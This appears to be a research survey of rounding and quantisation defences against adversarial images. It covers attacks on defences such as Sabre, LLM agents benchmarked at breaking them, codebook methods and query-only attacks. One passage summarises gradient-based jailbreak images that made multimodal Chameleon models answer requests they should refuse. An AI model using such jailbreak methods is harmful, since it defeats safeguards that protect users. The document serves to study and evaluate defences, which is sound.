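The strongest of these defences had kept more than 60% accuracy at a normalised distance of 0.01, the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues considered. Under the new attack accuracy fell to 0%, and every targeted attack reached its chosen label. (Athalye and colleagues give the same budget as a root-mean-square change of 0.05 in one place and 0.005 in another. Only 0.005 fits a normalised distance of 0.01, and it amounts to little more than one level on the 0-to-255 scale.)

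Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that quilting may resist an attacker better if the attacker doesn't know the exact quilting process. For instance, a defender could keep the patch database secret. The defence would then rely on secrecy, which would need to be tested separately with an attacker who builds a substitute database.

### Sabre and its four releases

Six years later the same kind of defence appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main computer security conferences. Sabre, by Alec Diallo and Paul Patras, filters an input by frequency, reconstructs it and passes the result to an adversarially trained classifier. Diallo and Patras claimed that attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% for the best earlier defence.

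Carlini (*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, 2024) pointed out that some of the published results could not be right. Sabre reportedly kept 92.66% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every picture grey. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% with one. A hundred steps of projected gradient descent reduced accuracy less than a single step did.

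Diallo and Patras replied that Sabre filters noisier inputs more strongly, which could explain better accuracy under attack. They accepted the theory about the budget of 0.5 but said that no particular attack is guaranteed to find the adversarial examples. That is true, so the 92.66% reflects the attack's failure and is little evidence of how robust Sabre is.

The Sabre paper describes no input rounding, and the first release of the code had none. The second and third releases rounded the inputs, and the fourth removed the rounding. Each release hid the gradient in a different way.

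| Release | Rounding | What misled the attack | Carlini's correction | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | An unnecessary gradient substitution | Remove it | 0% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| 2 | MNIST to 0 or 1, CIFAR-10 to tenths | A rounding function with a backward slope | Substitute the identity | 79% on MNIST, 0% on CIFAR-10 |
| 3 | 3 bits | A gradient of exactly zero | Leave out the rounding during the attack | 0% on CIFAR-10 |
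| 4 | None | Gradients that pointed the wrong way | Reverse the direction of each step | 4% on CIFAR-10 |

In the first release, Sabre's evaluation code replaced the filter's gradient with that of the identity function, even though the filter was differentiable. This is the reverse of the usual error, because gradient substitution helps an attack when the true gradient is useless, and here the true gradient was useful. With the substitution removed, MNIST accuracy fell below 5% after seven steps and to 0% after a hundred.

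Diallo and Patras accepted that result and added rounding, which they said had always belonged to the defence. The code chose the number of decimals from the attacker's expected budget. To keep the rounding differentiable, they wrote their own function. For a scaled pixel value z and a small coefficient e, it works out as

⌊z⌋ − e·z + (0 or 1)

where ⌊z⌋ is z rounded down, and the last term is 1 if z should round up. The first and last terms are constant between jumps, so the slope is −e. If the loss rises with the rounded value at a rate of 0.4, the attack computes −0.4e and lowers the pixel. A tiny e doesn't soften the error, because projected gradient descent uses only the sign. Every step moves at full size in the wrong direction.

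Once Carlini substituted the identity function, attacks succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 images, though on a network he had trained himself with the published code. On MNIST they succeeded on 21%. This rose to 100% when he rounded MNIST pixels to tenths instead of to 0 or 1, so the remaining robustness came from one-bit rounding and not from Sabre's filter. He also says Sabre did worse than rounding alone, citing a 13% attack success rate from Xu and colleagues. That comparison is less reliable because their tests of rounding alone used static attacks.

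The third release included a trained CIFAR-10 network that appeared to keep 90% accuracy under attack. One line of code rounded the reconstruction network's input to eight levels (3 bits) without supplying an approximate gradient, so the attack made no progress. Carlini removed the line while running the attack and restored it for the final test. Athalye and colleagues had found that attacks on thermometer encoding were much weaker when the forward pass left out the discretisation step, but omitting the rounding works here because an image rounded to 3 bits is close enough to the original.

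Diallo and Patras said that the fourth release, which has no rounding, matched the original experiments, although they had earlier called rounding a necessary part of the defence. Ordinary projected gradient descent raised the release's accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed the steps. He only guesses at why this worked, and Diallo and Patras did not check the adversarial examples he sent them. The evidence against the fourth release is therefore weaker than the evidence against the first, whose failure they conceded.

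### How to test a defence that processes its inputs

Diallo and Patras had not tried an attack designed for Sabre. They took "adaptive" to mean choosing the best of several standard attacks for each picture. Even a sincere attempt at an adaptive attack can miss a defence's weaknesses. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, although the designers of all thirteen had tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all of them, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and need careful tuning to each defence.

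The order of work in building an attack varies less than the attacks themselves. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into four steps, and the defences above show what can go wrong at each.

1. Run the whole defended system on clean pictures and confirm its accuracy. The system must include every filter and every rounding step, with the settings that the defender would use.
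2. Make the system differentiable. Keep the true gradient where it is useful, replace it where it is zero or misleading, and average over draws where the defence is random. Sabre's first release went wrong here by replacing a gradient that worked.
3. Take one step along the gradient and check that the loss rises. A step in a useless direction would have exposed the backward rounding in Sabre's second release.
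4. Extend the attack to many steps, and continue until more steps make no difference.

A result from the fourth step still needs checking against attacks that don't use the gradient. Carlini's list of these for Sabre includes random noise of the permitted size and an attack that uses only the final label. Diallo and Patras considered such attacks outside their threat model, which covered only attackers with access to gradients. Carlini replies that anyone who can compute a gradient can also ignore it, so a defence against white-box attackers must also withstand query-only attackers.

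The tester should also remove the parts of a defence one at a time, which is how Carlini traced Sabre's remaining robustness on MNIST to one-bit rounding. If the designers change the defence after an attack, the attack has to change too. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to a last measurement on test data, which loses its value if the designers keep adjusting the system afterwards. For example, running the old attack on Sabre's third release would have given 90%.

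A defender has to show that no attack works, which no list of checks can do, so a published robust accuracy is at best an upper limit, valid until someone finds a better attack. Designers can help by stating a claim that others can test, including the dataset, the distance, the budget and the attacker's knowledge, and by releasing the code and the trained network. Carlini could correct Sabre quickly because its code was public.

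### AI agents as attackers

AutoAdvExBench also tests how much of this work language models can do alone. Carlini, Rando and colleagues collected 51 implementations of defences from 46 papers, including feature squeezing and thermometer encoding. They started from about 612,000 papers and narrowed them down to 211 suitable ones with public code, but could not get most of the code to run. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, whose teachers had rewritten them to be easy to analyse.

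The most recent of these results come from the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), published in July. The row for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from the March version. In this benchmark, an agent (a language model that can read files and run code) receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It must return altered images within the budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. The attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of the accuracy on the unaltered images.

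| Attacker | Course defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. The gap between the columns comes largely from the state of research code. In the March tests, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

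Of the 51 research defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 to run in the required form, made 22 differentiable, carried out a useful single attack step on 13 and successfully attacked 11. Most failures to make a defence differentiable involved an operation with no obvious differentiable version. In one case, the agent supplied a gradient that was just the sum of the input pixels, which is not zero but is useless for finding adversarial examples.

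Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced the accuracy of one version of Sabre from 99.8% to 3.1% and another from 87.9% to 18.6%, but no agent broke a third version, which stayed at 99.2%. The agents also left the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence at 83.7%, although human researchers had already removed most of its robustness with the adaptive attacks described earlier.

The benchmark's success rates can't reach 100% because some of its defences are forms of adversarial training that work. The best CIFAR-10 network in the public ranking keeps well over half of its clean accuracy under attack, so no known attack on a network like that would count as a success under the benchmark's rule. Carlini and Rando's group also warn that they may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings, so a successful attack on their copy of a defence does not prove that the original is broken.

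These results only partly contradict Tramèr and colleagues, who said that no fixed procedure could replace tuning an attack to each defence. The agents do that tuning, because they write and revise a new attack for each defence. In March, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so a designer can reasonably run one before publishing. If the agent succeeds, anyone can check the altered pictures against the perturbation budget and the classifier's labels. If it fails, the designer has learned little, because the agent may have been unable to run the code.

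## Choosing pixel levels from the data, and why this fails on complex images

Bit-depth reduction and thermometer encoding space their levels evenly, regardless of the images. An obvious improvement is to put the levels where the pixel values are. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy case in which even spacing fails. Suppose each image is a single pixel, with a value near 0.6 in one class and near 1 in the other. One-bit rounding turns every pixel into 1, so no classifier can tell the classes apart. Levels at 0.6 and 1 would keep the classes separate, and an attacker would have to change a pixel by about 0.2 to make it round to the other level.

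Chen and colleagues tested whether levels chosen this way resist white-box attacks better than evenly spaced ones. They found a large benefit only on very simple datasets, and their explanation for this doesn't depend on any particular attack.

### Deriving a codebook

The defence replaces each pixel with the nearest entry in a fixed list called the codebook. For colour pictures, each entry is a combination of red, green and blue values. The entries should be far apart, so that a small change doesn't move a pixel from one to another, but there must be enough of them for the classifier to recognise the picture.

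The main algorithm builds the codebook from the training images:

1. Count how often each colour occurs.
2. Add the most common colour to the codebook.
3. Delete every pixel within a distance r of that colour, and start again with the remaining pixels until the codebook has k entries.

Any two entries are then at least r apart. For codebooks of 100 or more colours, Chen and colleagues used an r of 16 on the 0–255 scale, twice the usual budget of 8. At that spacing, a pixel that exactly matches an entry is safe, but one between two entries may not be.

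They also tried k-medoids, a standard clustering method. It starts with k random pixels from the data and swaps one of them for another pixel whenever the swap reduces the total distance from every pixel to the nearest of the k.

### The attack and its results

The attack was gradient substitution, with a weighted average of the entries c₁ to c_k as the stand-in:

h(x) = Σₜ cₜ · e^(−α·‖x − cₜ‖) / Σₜ e^(−α·‖x − cₜ‖)

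Nearby entries get most of the weight, and a larger α brings the average closer to the nearest entry. Unlike the identity function, this stand-in depends on where the entries are.

The results below use k-medoids codebooks with two entries for the greyscale datasets and 300 for the colour ones. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothing, and GTSRB contains photographs of German traffic signs. The networks were not retrained on the processed images.

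| Dataset | Network's training | L∞ budget | Clean, no codebook | Clean, codebook | Attacked, no codebook | Attacked, codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0.3 | 99.17% | 98.81% | 0.00% | 75.43% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 0.3 | 98.40% | 98.17% | 92.72% | 97.20% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 0.1 | 91.18% | 82.45% | 0.00% | 48.44% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 0.1 | 86.26% | 84.84% | 71.53% | 73.63% |
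| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 2/255 | 95.01% | 92.73% | 4.20% | 8.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 8/255 | 87.25% | 86.97% | 45.50% | 46.68% |
| GTSRB | Ordinary | 8/255 | 97.35% | 97.31% | 7.83% | 14.61% |
| GTSRB | Adversarial | 8/255 | 94.11% | 93.98% | 74.34% | 75.56% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 1/255 | 94.50% | 92.30% | 27.50% | 33.80% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 4/255 | 96.40% | 94.90% | 5.20% | 12.20% |

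The codebook helps considerably on MNIST and less on Fashion-MNIST. On colour photographs it adds a few points at most. The ImageNet figures for the ordinary network are too favourable because the attack used only one step.

With an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about the same number of colours, choosing the colours from the data preserved more clean accuracy than spacing them evenly, but did not improve robustness. With eight evenly spaced levels per channel (512 colours), the network scored 83.66% on clean pictures and 9.12% under attack. With 500 colours chosen by the main algorithm, it scored 91.21% and 9.01%. When Chen and colleagues retrained the network on the processed pictures, the evenly spaced levels did better under attack (28.13% against 19.81%).

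Very small codebooks look more robust, but they reduce accuracy on clean images. With two colours and retraining, accuracy was 46.70% under an attack with a budget of only 2/255, and clean accuracy fell to 68.50%. The adversarially trained network, without any codebook, had about the same accuracy under attack at four times that budget and 87.25% accuracy on clean images.

### How many pixels the attacker can push across

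A simple calculation shows why adding or removing levels doesn't help. With b bits there are 2^b − 1 rounding thresholds, and an attacker can push a pixel across one if its value lies within ε on either side. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share within reach is

2ε · (2^b − 1), or 1 if this is larger

Crossing a threshold moves a value by 1/(2^b − 1). The table uses ε = 8/255, and its last column gives the L2 size of the change that reaches the classifier if the attacker pushes every available value in a CIFAR-10 picture across a threshold.

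| Bit depth | Share within reach | Size of each jump | L2 change after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 1.000 | 13.9 |
| 2 | 18.8% | 0.333 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 43.9% | 0.143 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 94.1% | 0.067 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.032 | 1.8 |

Without rounding, the L2 change would be at most 1.74. With rounding to one bit, only about 193 of the 3,072 values can cross the rounding threshold, but each that does changes from black to white or from white to black.

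These figures somewhat overstate the attacker's power, because a pixel just below a threshold can cross only upwards, which may not be the direction that helps the attack. The share of pixels that can cross in a given direction is ε · (2^b − 1). Multiplying this by the size of the jump gives an average change of ε at any bit depth, as in the earlier 3-bit example.

Handwritten digits avoid this problem because most of their pixels are close to black or white. If pixel values were spread evenly, an attack with the usual MNIST budget of 0.3 could push 60% of them across the threshold at 0.5. Chen and colleagues found that only about 47 of the 784 pixels in the median digit, or 6%, could change level.

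CIFAR-10 has no such gaps. Its training pictures contain about 4 million distinct colours, and the most crowded region, a cube reaching 8 levels either way in each channel, holds nearly 1.6 million pixels, or about 3% of the total. The crowded regions lie along the line of greys, so the main algorithm picks most of its codebook entries there, and they represent strong colours badly. For the median picture, the attacker can choose among roughly 300²⁷⁶ different codebook outputs, compared with 2⁴⁷, or about 140 trillion, for the median digit.

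### The separation condition

Chen and colleagues also proved a condition under which a codebook does work. They assume that a picture starts with only a few true colours, any two of which are at least Γ apart, and that noise then moves each pixel by at most Γ/8. The true colours aren't given to the algorithm, but with enough training data the codebook entries are probably within a small distance ν of them. The attacker may move each pixel by up to 5ν.

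After the attack, these distances hold for every pixel:

- to its own codebook entry, at most Γ/8 + 5ν + ν
- to any other entry, at least Γ − Γ/8 − 5ν − ν

The first is smaller than the second whenever Γ > 16ν. Every pixel then still maps to its own codebook entry, so the attack doesn't change the classifier's input. The classifier must still tolerate errors of up to ν in the codebook colours, so the result turns robustness to small colour errors into robustness to attacks five times as large.

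For digits the true colours are black and white, so Γ = 1. ν can then be almost 1/16, which covers attacks of up to about 0.31, just above the usual budget. The condition requires every pixel to lie within 0.125 of black or white, and most do. For photographs with an attack budget of 8 levels, ν must be at least 1.6 and Γ more than 25.6. With ν at 1.6, every pixel would have to lie within about 3 levels of a true colour, leaving the values in between unused. The same test applies to any other kind of image, including the grey levels of CT scans.

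Real digits don't meet the condition perfectly, so Chen and colleagues also checked them one at a time. For each pixel, they listed the entries it could reach within the budget, and they ran the classifier on every possible combination. If the label is always right, no attack within the budget can succeed on that digit. This certified 96.43% of 10,000 test digits at a budget of 0.1, against 94.18% for the best earlier method they cite. The figure dropped to 69.01% at 0.15 and to 4.31% at 0.3.

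The drop is mostly due to limited computing time. At a budget of 0.3, they skipped any digit with more than 2²⁵ (about 34 million) combinations, which excluded 95.67% of the digits. For the adversarially trained network, the true robust accuracy at 0.3 therefore lies between the 4% they could prove and the 97% they measured under their attack.

There is an argument for why the method fails on photographs, but no comparable proof. Suppose the values between 0 and 1 form many narrow stripes that alternate between two classes. With far fewer levels than stripes, rounding mixes the classes and accuracy collapses. With about as many levels as stripes, neighbouring levels are so close that an attacker can easily push a value from one to the next. Chen and colleagues think ordinary networks divide the space around real pictures in much this way, since tiny changes fool them. Adversarial training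 widens the stripes, but then the training has already provided the robustness and rounding can add little, which fits the gain of about one point on CIFAR-10.

### Learning the thresholds during training

Another approach is to let the network find its own levels. Khalid, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *QuSecNets*, put a layer in front of the network that replaces each rounding threshold tₖ with a smooth S-shaped step:

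y = 1/(n − 1) · Σₖ 1 / (1 + e^(−z·(x − tₖ)))

Here n is the number of levels and z sets how steep the steps are. The curve is differentiable, so ordinary training can adjust the thresholds. Each pixel position has its own set of thresholds. Khalid and colleagues used z = 50 for fixed thresholds and z = 5 for learned ones.

With z = 5, the layer hardly rounds. If there is one threshold at 0.5, the slope of the curve is 0.35 at black and white and 1.25 at the threshold, so the layer weakens changes to dark and light pixels and slightly strengthens changes to grey ones. With z = 50, it rounds properly, but the gradient practically vanishes at a black pixel, where the slope is less than a billionth.

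The attacker in these tests could see the network's parameters but used old attacks: the one-step FGSM, the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack with 100 iterations, and JSMA. The targeted attacks started from only ten pictures. Fixed thresholds raised MNIST accuracy under FGSM from 1.48% to 97.51% at a budget of 0.3, but FGSM is a weak test when gradients are close to zero. Against Carlini–Wagner, with changes limited to 0.1 per pixel, accuracy was 88% on MNIST and 54% on CIFAR-10, and it fell sharply at 0.2. The layer did little against JSMA, which makes large changes to a few pixels. Khalid and colleagues ran neither projected gradient descent nor gradient substitution, so their results give little evidence of how the layer would perform against an adaptive attacker.

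### Random codebooks with a provable bound

Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, build a new codebook of colours for every picture. They sample pixels from the picture, add random noise and choose a few well-separated colours from the result. They then add fresh noise to every pixel and replace the pixel with the nearest of these colours. A pixel close to one colour almost always gets that colour, with or without an attack, while one halfway between two colours gets either at random, so a small change to its value only shifts the odds.

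The noise makes a proof possible. An attack changes the probability distribution of the pictures that reach the classifier, and the KL divergence, D, measures how different the two distributions are. Let m be the probability of the right label minus that of the most likely wrong one, before the attack. Zhang and Liang showed that the attack lowers m by at most √(2D), so the right label stays the most likely if

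D < m² / 2

The defender can then classify the picture many times and take a majority vote. Since m is at most 1, D has to stay below 0.5 even for a perfect classifier.

For noise alone, D is at most N·ε²/(2σ²), where N is the number of pixel values and σ the strength of the noise. A 299×299 colour picture, the usual input size for the ImageNet network in these tests, has 268,203 values. With σ = 32 and a change of one level on the 0–255 scale, the bound is 131, hundreds of times too large. The codebook reduces the bound to about a third, but it still falls below 0.5 only for changes smaller than about 0.1 of a level, which an 8-bit file cannot store. This threshold agrees with the limit Zhang and Liang report for ImageNet.

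The measured accuracies on 1,000 ImageNet pictures were far better than the proof. The budgets are on the 0–255 scale.

| Defence | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Rounding to 2 bits | 20.4% | 8.7% | 3.4% |
| Noise only | 57.3% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
| Noise and random codebook | 56.0% | 46.0% | 29.4% |

At the smallest budget, all of the benefit comes from the noise, and the codebook helps only at larger budgets. Zhang and Liang used a serious adaptive attack, which replaced the quantisation step with a smooth weighted average of the colours and averaged 100 random gradients at each step. Its main weakness is that it took only ten steps. They also made the adversarial examples against the smooth version and then tested them on the real one, a shortcut that had worked badly against thermometer encoding. This probably mattered less here, because the smooth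 version scored about the same when they attacked it directly.

On MNIST, the defended network kept 94.4% accuracy under a 40-step attack with a budget of 0.1, compared with 12.0% for the undefended network. Zhang and Liang mention that Gowal and colleagues had certified 97.7% accuracy on MNIST by changing how the network is trained. The advantage of the random codebook is therefore that it works with an existing network.

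*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) supports the same conclusion with a separate test of randomised rounding. Its attack combined gradient substitution with averaging over randomness on 100 ImageNet pictures. High-confidence adversarial examples defeated ordinary bit-depth reduction with a distortion below 0.02, but needed more than 0.025 or 0.035 against the randomised version, depending on the amount of randomness. Randomness therefore increased the distortion an attack needed but didn't prevent the attack.

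### Replacing whole patches

Dong and Mao (2023), in *Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization*, extended the random codebook to hold small patches of the picture instead of single colours. One version cuts the picture into separate squares, adds noise, groups similar squares into k clusters and replaces each square with the centre of its cluster. The other slides a window across the picture one pixel at a time, so that many patches cover each pixel, and takes a weighted average of the patches' replacements.

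With 4×4 windows and 25 clusters, the sliding version scored 77.57% on clean CIFAR-10 images, 68.04% at a budget of 8/255 and 62.04% at 16/255. The classifier had only ordinary training. Single-colour random codebooks did far worse in the same tests, scoring 19.77% at 8/255 with ten colours and 2.16% with 25.

These results look too good, because doubling the attack budget lowered the sliding version's accuracy by only six points, while an adversarially trained network in the same comparison fell from 58.65% to 22.08%. A larger budget that hardly helps the attacker is a common sign of gradient masking. Dong and Mao attacked with 20 steps of projected gradient descent (40 on MNIST), but they don't say how they carried the gradient back through the choice of the nearest patch, or whether they averaged over the noise. Until someone runs an attack that does both, 68.04% is a weak upper limit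 on accuracy under attack.

Their claim of higher certified accuracy is also weaker than it sounds. They estimated the KL divergence by fitting statistical models to random samples, and the estimates changed greatly with the models' settings. They also measured the divergence for particular attacked images, whereas a certificate must cover every possible attack within the budget.

### Image tokens in multimodal models

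Codebooks have since become common for reasons unrelated to security. Many models that handle both text and pictures turn a picture into tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary. An encoder network converts the picture into a sequence of vectors, and a quantiser replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. This is the same rule used for pixel colours, applied to features that a network has computed.

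The quantiser blocks the gradient just as rounding does, but an attacker can substitute another gradient. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to imitate the quantiser in Meta's Chameleon models. They used the networks' gradients to design images that made the models answer requests they should refuse. They had white-box access and put no limit on how much the image changed. Images made with one kind of network worked for 70.0% of requests while that network replaced the quantiser, but for none once the real quantiser was restored. With another kind, which predicted the tokens themselves, the success rate fell from 71.3% to 47.5%. This is further evidence that an attack should use the real defence in the forward pass.

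The first systematic test with small changes came two years later, in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) pushed the vectors before the quantiser as far as possible from their original positions, an attack that requires neither the labels nor the codebook. They also attacked whole systems, passing the gradient straight through the quantiser as if it were the identity function. With UniTok, a widely used tokeniser, quantisation gave no visible protection, and accuracy on a ten-class subset of ImageNet fell from 99.2% to 0.0% at a budget of 2/255.

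Bhagwatkar and colleagues did improve robustness with adversarial training. They retrained only the encoder, on unlabelled images, so that attacked and clean versions of an image would produce similar vectors. After training at 8/255, UniTok's accuracy on the same subset was 82.7% under attack at a budget of 4/255 and 97.8% on clean images. On the full ImageNet, its accuracy under attack was only 23.6%, and its clean accuracy fell from 67.3% to 58.3%.

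Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, repeated the exercise on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and close-up pictures of skin. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a diseased image scores higher than a healthy one. Their budget of 2/255 is on a scale from −1 to 1, so it equals one level on the 0–255 scale.

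Which attack works depends on how the system uses the tokens. Some systems turn them back into a picture and classify that. For these systems, an attack that used the diagnosis and the classifier's gradients reduced the area from between 0.85 and 0.95 to 0.013 or less with all four tokenisers. The area fell to 0.000 with one that rounds each feature to evenly spaced levels, much as bit-depth reduction does with pixels. Systems that classify the tokens directly kept an area of 0.74 to 0.78 under the same attack. A different attack, which used only the public tokeniser, did most damage to direct classification with MedITok, a tokeniser trained on medical images, reducing the area from 0.919 to 0.239.

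This experiment also shows that the earlier count of pixels that can change level measures how much room an attacker has, but not how much harm an attack does. Loughzali and colleagues ran a version of the second attack that stopped pushing each vector once its token changed. It changed 99.3% of MedITok's tokens, slightly more than the full attack, yet the area fell only to 0.868. The damage came from how far the vectors moved beyond the boundary.

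They tried six defences, which added noise to the picture or the quantiser, or retrained the encoder, the decoder or both. None fixed every failure, and several stopped working once the attack passed gradients through the defended quantiser.

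## Attackers who can only query the classifier

Rounding can protect a classifier from an attacker who can only query it if rounding makes the classifier's answers less informative. Rounding also hides gradients, but this attacker has no access to them anyway.

The attacker learns least from a service that returns a label without probabilities. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack for this case in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. It starts with a large change to the image that already produces a wrong label, then shrinks the change while keeping the label wrong. They argued that simple defences would be less effective against decision-based attacks than against attacks that use gradients or probabilities.

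### Finding the boundary from yes-or-no answers

HopSkipJump, a later and more efficient attack, works like this:

1. Start from any picture that the classifier gets wrong, such as the original with heavy noise added.
2. Submit the picture halfway between this one and the original. If the label is still wrong, continue from the halfway picture, and otherwise search the other half. About ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the starting distance.
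3. At the boundary, submit B copies of the picture, each with a small random change. The answers show which changes keep the label wrong.
4. Combine the answers into a direction, step that way into the wrong label's region, and search back towards the original as in step 2. Repeat until the queries run out.

The direction in step 4 is an average:

direction ≈ (1/B) · Σ φ(x + α·u_b) · u_b

Here x is the boundary picture, u_b is a random direction and α is the size of the change. φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. Suppose four copies change one pixel by +1, −1, +1 and −1, and their labels are wrong, right, wrong and wrong. Multiplying each change by its φ gives +1, +1, +1 and −1, which average +0.5, so the attacker should raise the pixel.

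*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes a related attack, QEBA, which draws its random changes from a smaller space. QEBA needs fewer queries because it has fewer possible directions to try.

### Why rounding wastes queries

Many ImageNet classifiers take a 224×224 colour picture, which has 150,528 values. A random change with an L2 length of 1 moves each value by about 0.0026. With 4-bit rounding the levels are 0.067 apart, so if the values are spread evenly, only about 3% of them cross a rounding threshold. Rounding removes the other 97% of the changes before they reach the classifier, but the average above counts them as if they had influenced the answer. If the change is a thousand times smaller, only about five values cross, and sometimes none do. The rounded picture is then the same as before the change, and the query is wasted.

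Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured the effect on ResNet-18, a standard ImageNet network. They allowed 5,000 queries per image and recorded the average L2 distance between 1,000 original images and their adversarial versions. The table gives the results for the best settings they found, using HopSkipJump to produce any wrong label and QEBA to produce a chosen one. "Aware" means that the attack accounts for the rounding.

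| Rounding | Any wrong label, unaware | Any wrong label, aware | Chosen label, unaware | Chosen label, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – | 19.1 | – |
| 8 bits | 5.0 | 3.9 | 26.5 | 20.6 |
| 6 bits | 7.5 | 3.9 | 39.4 | 23.3 |
| 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 | 56.4 | 28.8 |

Against an unaware attacker, 4-bit rounding nearly triples the change needed. Spread evenly, a change of 9.7 would be about 6 levels per value on the 0–255 scale, and 3.1 would be about 2. The benefit disappears against an aware attacker who accepts any wrong label. It shrinks but remains if that attacker wants a particular label, since the change needed, 28.8, is still 51% more than QEBA needed without rounding.

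The attack's settings matter as much as its design. With HopSkipJump's default step size, the unaware attack needed a distance of 32.3 at 4 bits and 29.1 at 8 bits. The best step-size setting at 4 bits was 10,000 times the default. This fits the explanation above, because larger changes push more values across thresholds. A defender who ran the attack at its default settings would conclude that rounding makes the classifier about nine times harder to fool.

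An attacker who does not know the preprocessing cannot make up for it with more queries. Sitawarin and colleagues ran QEBA with up to 50,000 queries against resizing and JPEG compression. The distance between the adversarial and original images stopped falling after about 10,000 queries, and the attack unaware of the preprocessing never reached a distance as small as the aware attack did.

### Attacks that allow for the preprocessor

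Cropping and resizing are the easiest steps to bypass. If a service cuts a 256×256 picture down to its central 224×224 pixels, changes to the border have no effect. The attacker can submit pictures that are already 224×224, run an ordinary attack on them, then restore the original border. This lowered HopSkipJump's average distance from 4.2 to 3.6, the same as with no cropping.

Resizing wastes much more. Nearest-neighbour resizing from 1024×1024 to 224×224 keeps about one pixel in 21 and discards the rest. The unaware attack changes all of them, so its distance should grow by a factor of about √21, or 4.6. It did, from 3.6 to 16.5. (The sevenfold increase in the paper's abstract uses the default step size.) An aware attacker works on the small picture and then calculates the smallest change to the large one that produces it:

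δ = M⁺ (x′ₘ − xₘ)

M is the resizing matrix, M⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, xₘ is the resized original and x′ₘ is the small adversarial image. The average distance fell back to 3.7.

Rounding is harder to bypass, because the attacker cannot make arbitrarily small moves among rounded pictures. Sitawarin and colleagues instead changed how the attacker interprets each answer. The attacker rounds every random copy before submitting it, and uses the difference between the rounded pictures in the average. For example, if two pixels at 0.29 and 0.34 are both raised by 0.015, only the first changes level at 4 bits, because it crosses the threshold at 0.30 while the second stays below the next threshold at 0.367. An ordinary attacker would attribute the classifier's answer to both pixels, but an attacker who accounts for the rounding attributes it to the first alone. The attacker then uses gradient substitution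 to carry the direction back to the original pixels.

At the end, the attacker looks for the picture z closest to the original x that still fools the classifier after preprocessing t:

minimise ‖z − x‖² + λ · ‖t(z) − x′‖²

where x′ is the adversarial picture found so far and λ sets how closely the processed z must match it. Ten values of λ cost one query each. This last step can save a lot of distance. To turn a pixel of 0.29 into the level 0.333, for example, the attacker only has to move it just past 0.30, and the rounding does the rest. That probably explains why the aware attack needed a smaller change at 4 bits (3.1) than without rounding (3.6).

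The same pattern was stronger for JPEG compression at quality 60, with a distance of 9.2 for the unaware attack and 1.5 for the aware one. Compression by a neural network was more robust. Against one such compressor, knowing the preprocessing reduced the distance only from 25.1 to 15.8.

Real services usually apply several preprocessing steps in a row, and against these an attack that knows the steps regains less of its effectiveness than the paper's abstract suggests. When images were resized from 1024 to 256 pixels, cropped to 224 and rounded to 8 bits, QEBA needed a distance of 122.4 without knowledge of the steps and 97.9 with it, compared with 19.1 against the network alone.

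Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) had already accounted for resizing in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* by changing how a decision-based attack draws its random copies. They found that most defences against image-scaling attacks failed when the attacker also targeted the classifier behind them. When Sitawarin and colleagues adapted that method to 4-bit rounding, it reached 6.4, between the results for the unaware attack and their own.

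### Identifying an unknown preprocessor

An attacker who doesn't know the preprocessing can identify it by guessing and checking. The attacker first finds two images that differ by one level in one pixel value but get different labels. Two binary searches between any two differently labelled images produce such a pair in about 40 queries. The pair is useful because almost any further change is likely to give both images the same label.

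The attacker then guesses a preprocessor and changes both pictures in ways that this preprocessor would erase. For example, if the guess is a crop to 224 pixels, the attacker changes only the border. If the guess is right, the network receives the same inputs as before, and the two labels still differ. If it is wrong, some of the changes reach the network, and at least one label will probably change. Repeating the test with new changes makes a false match unlikely.

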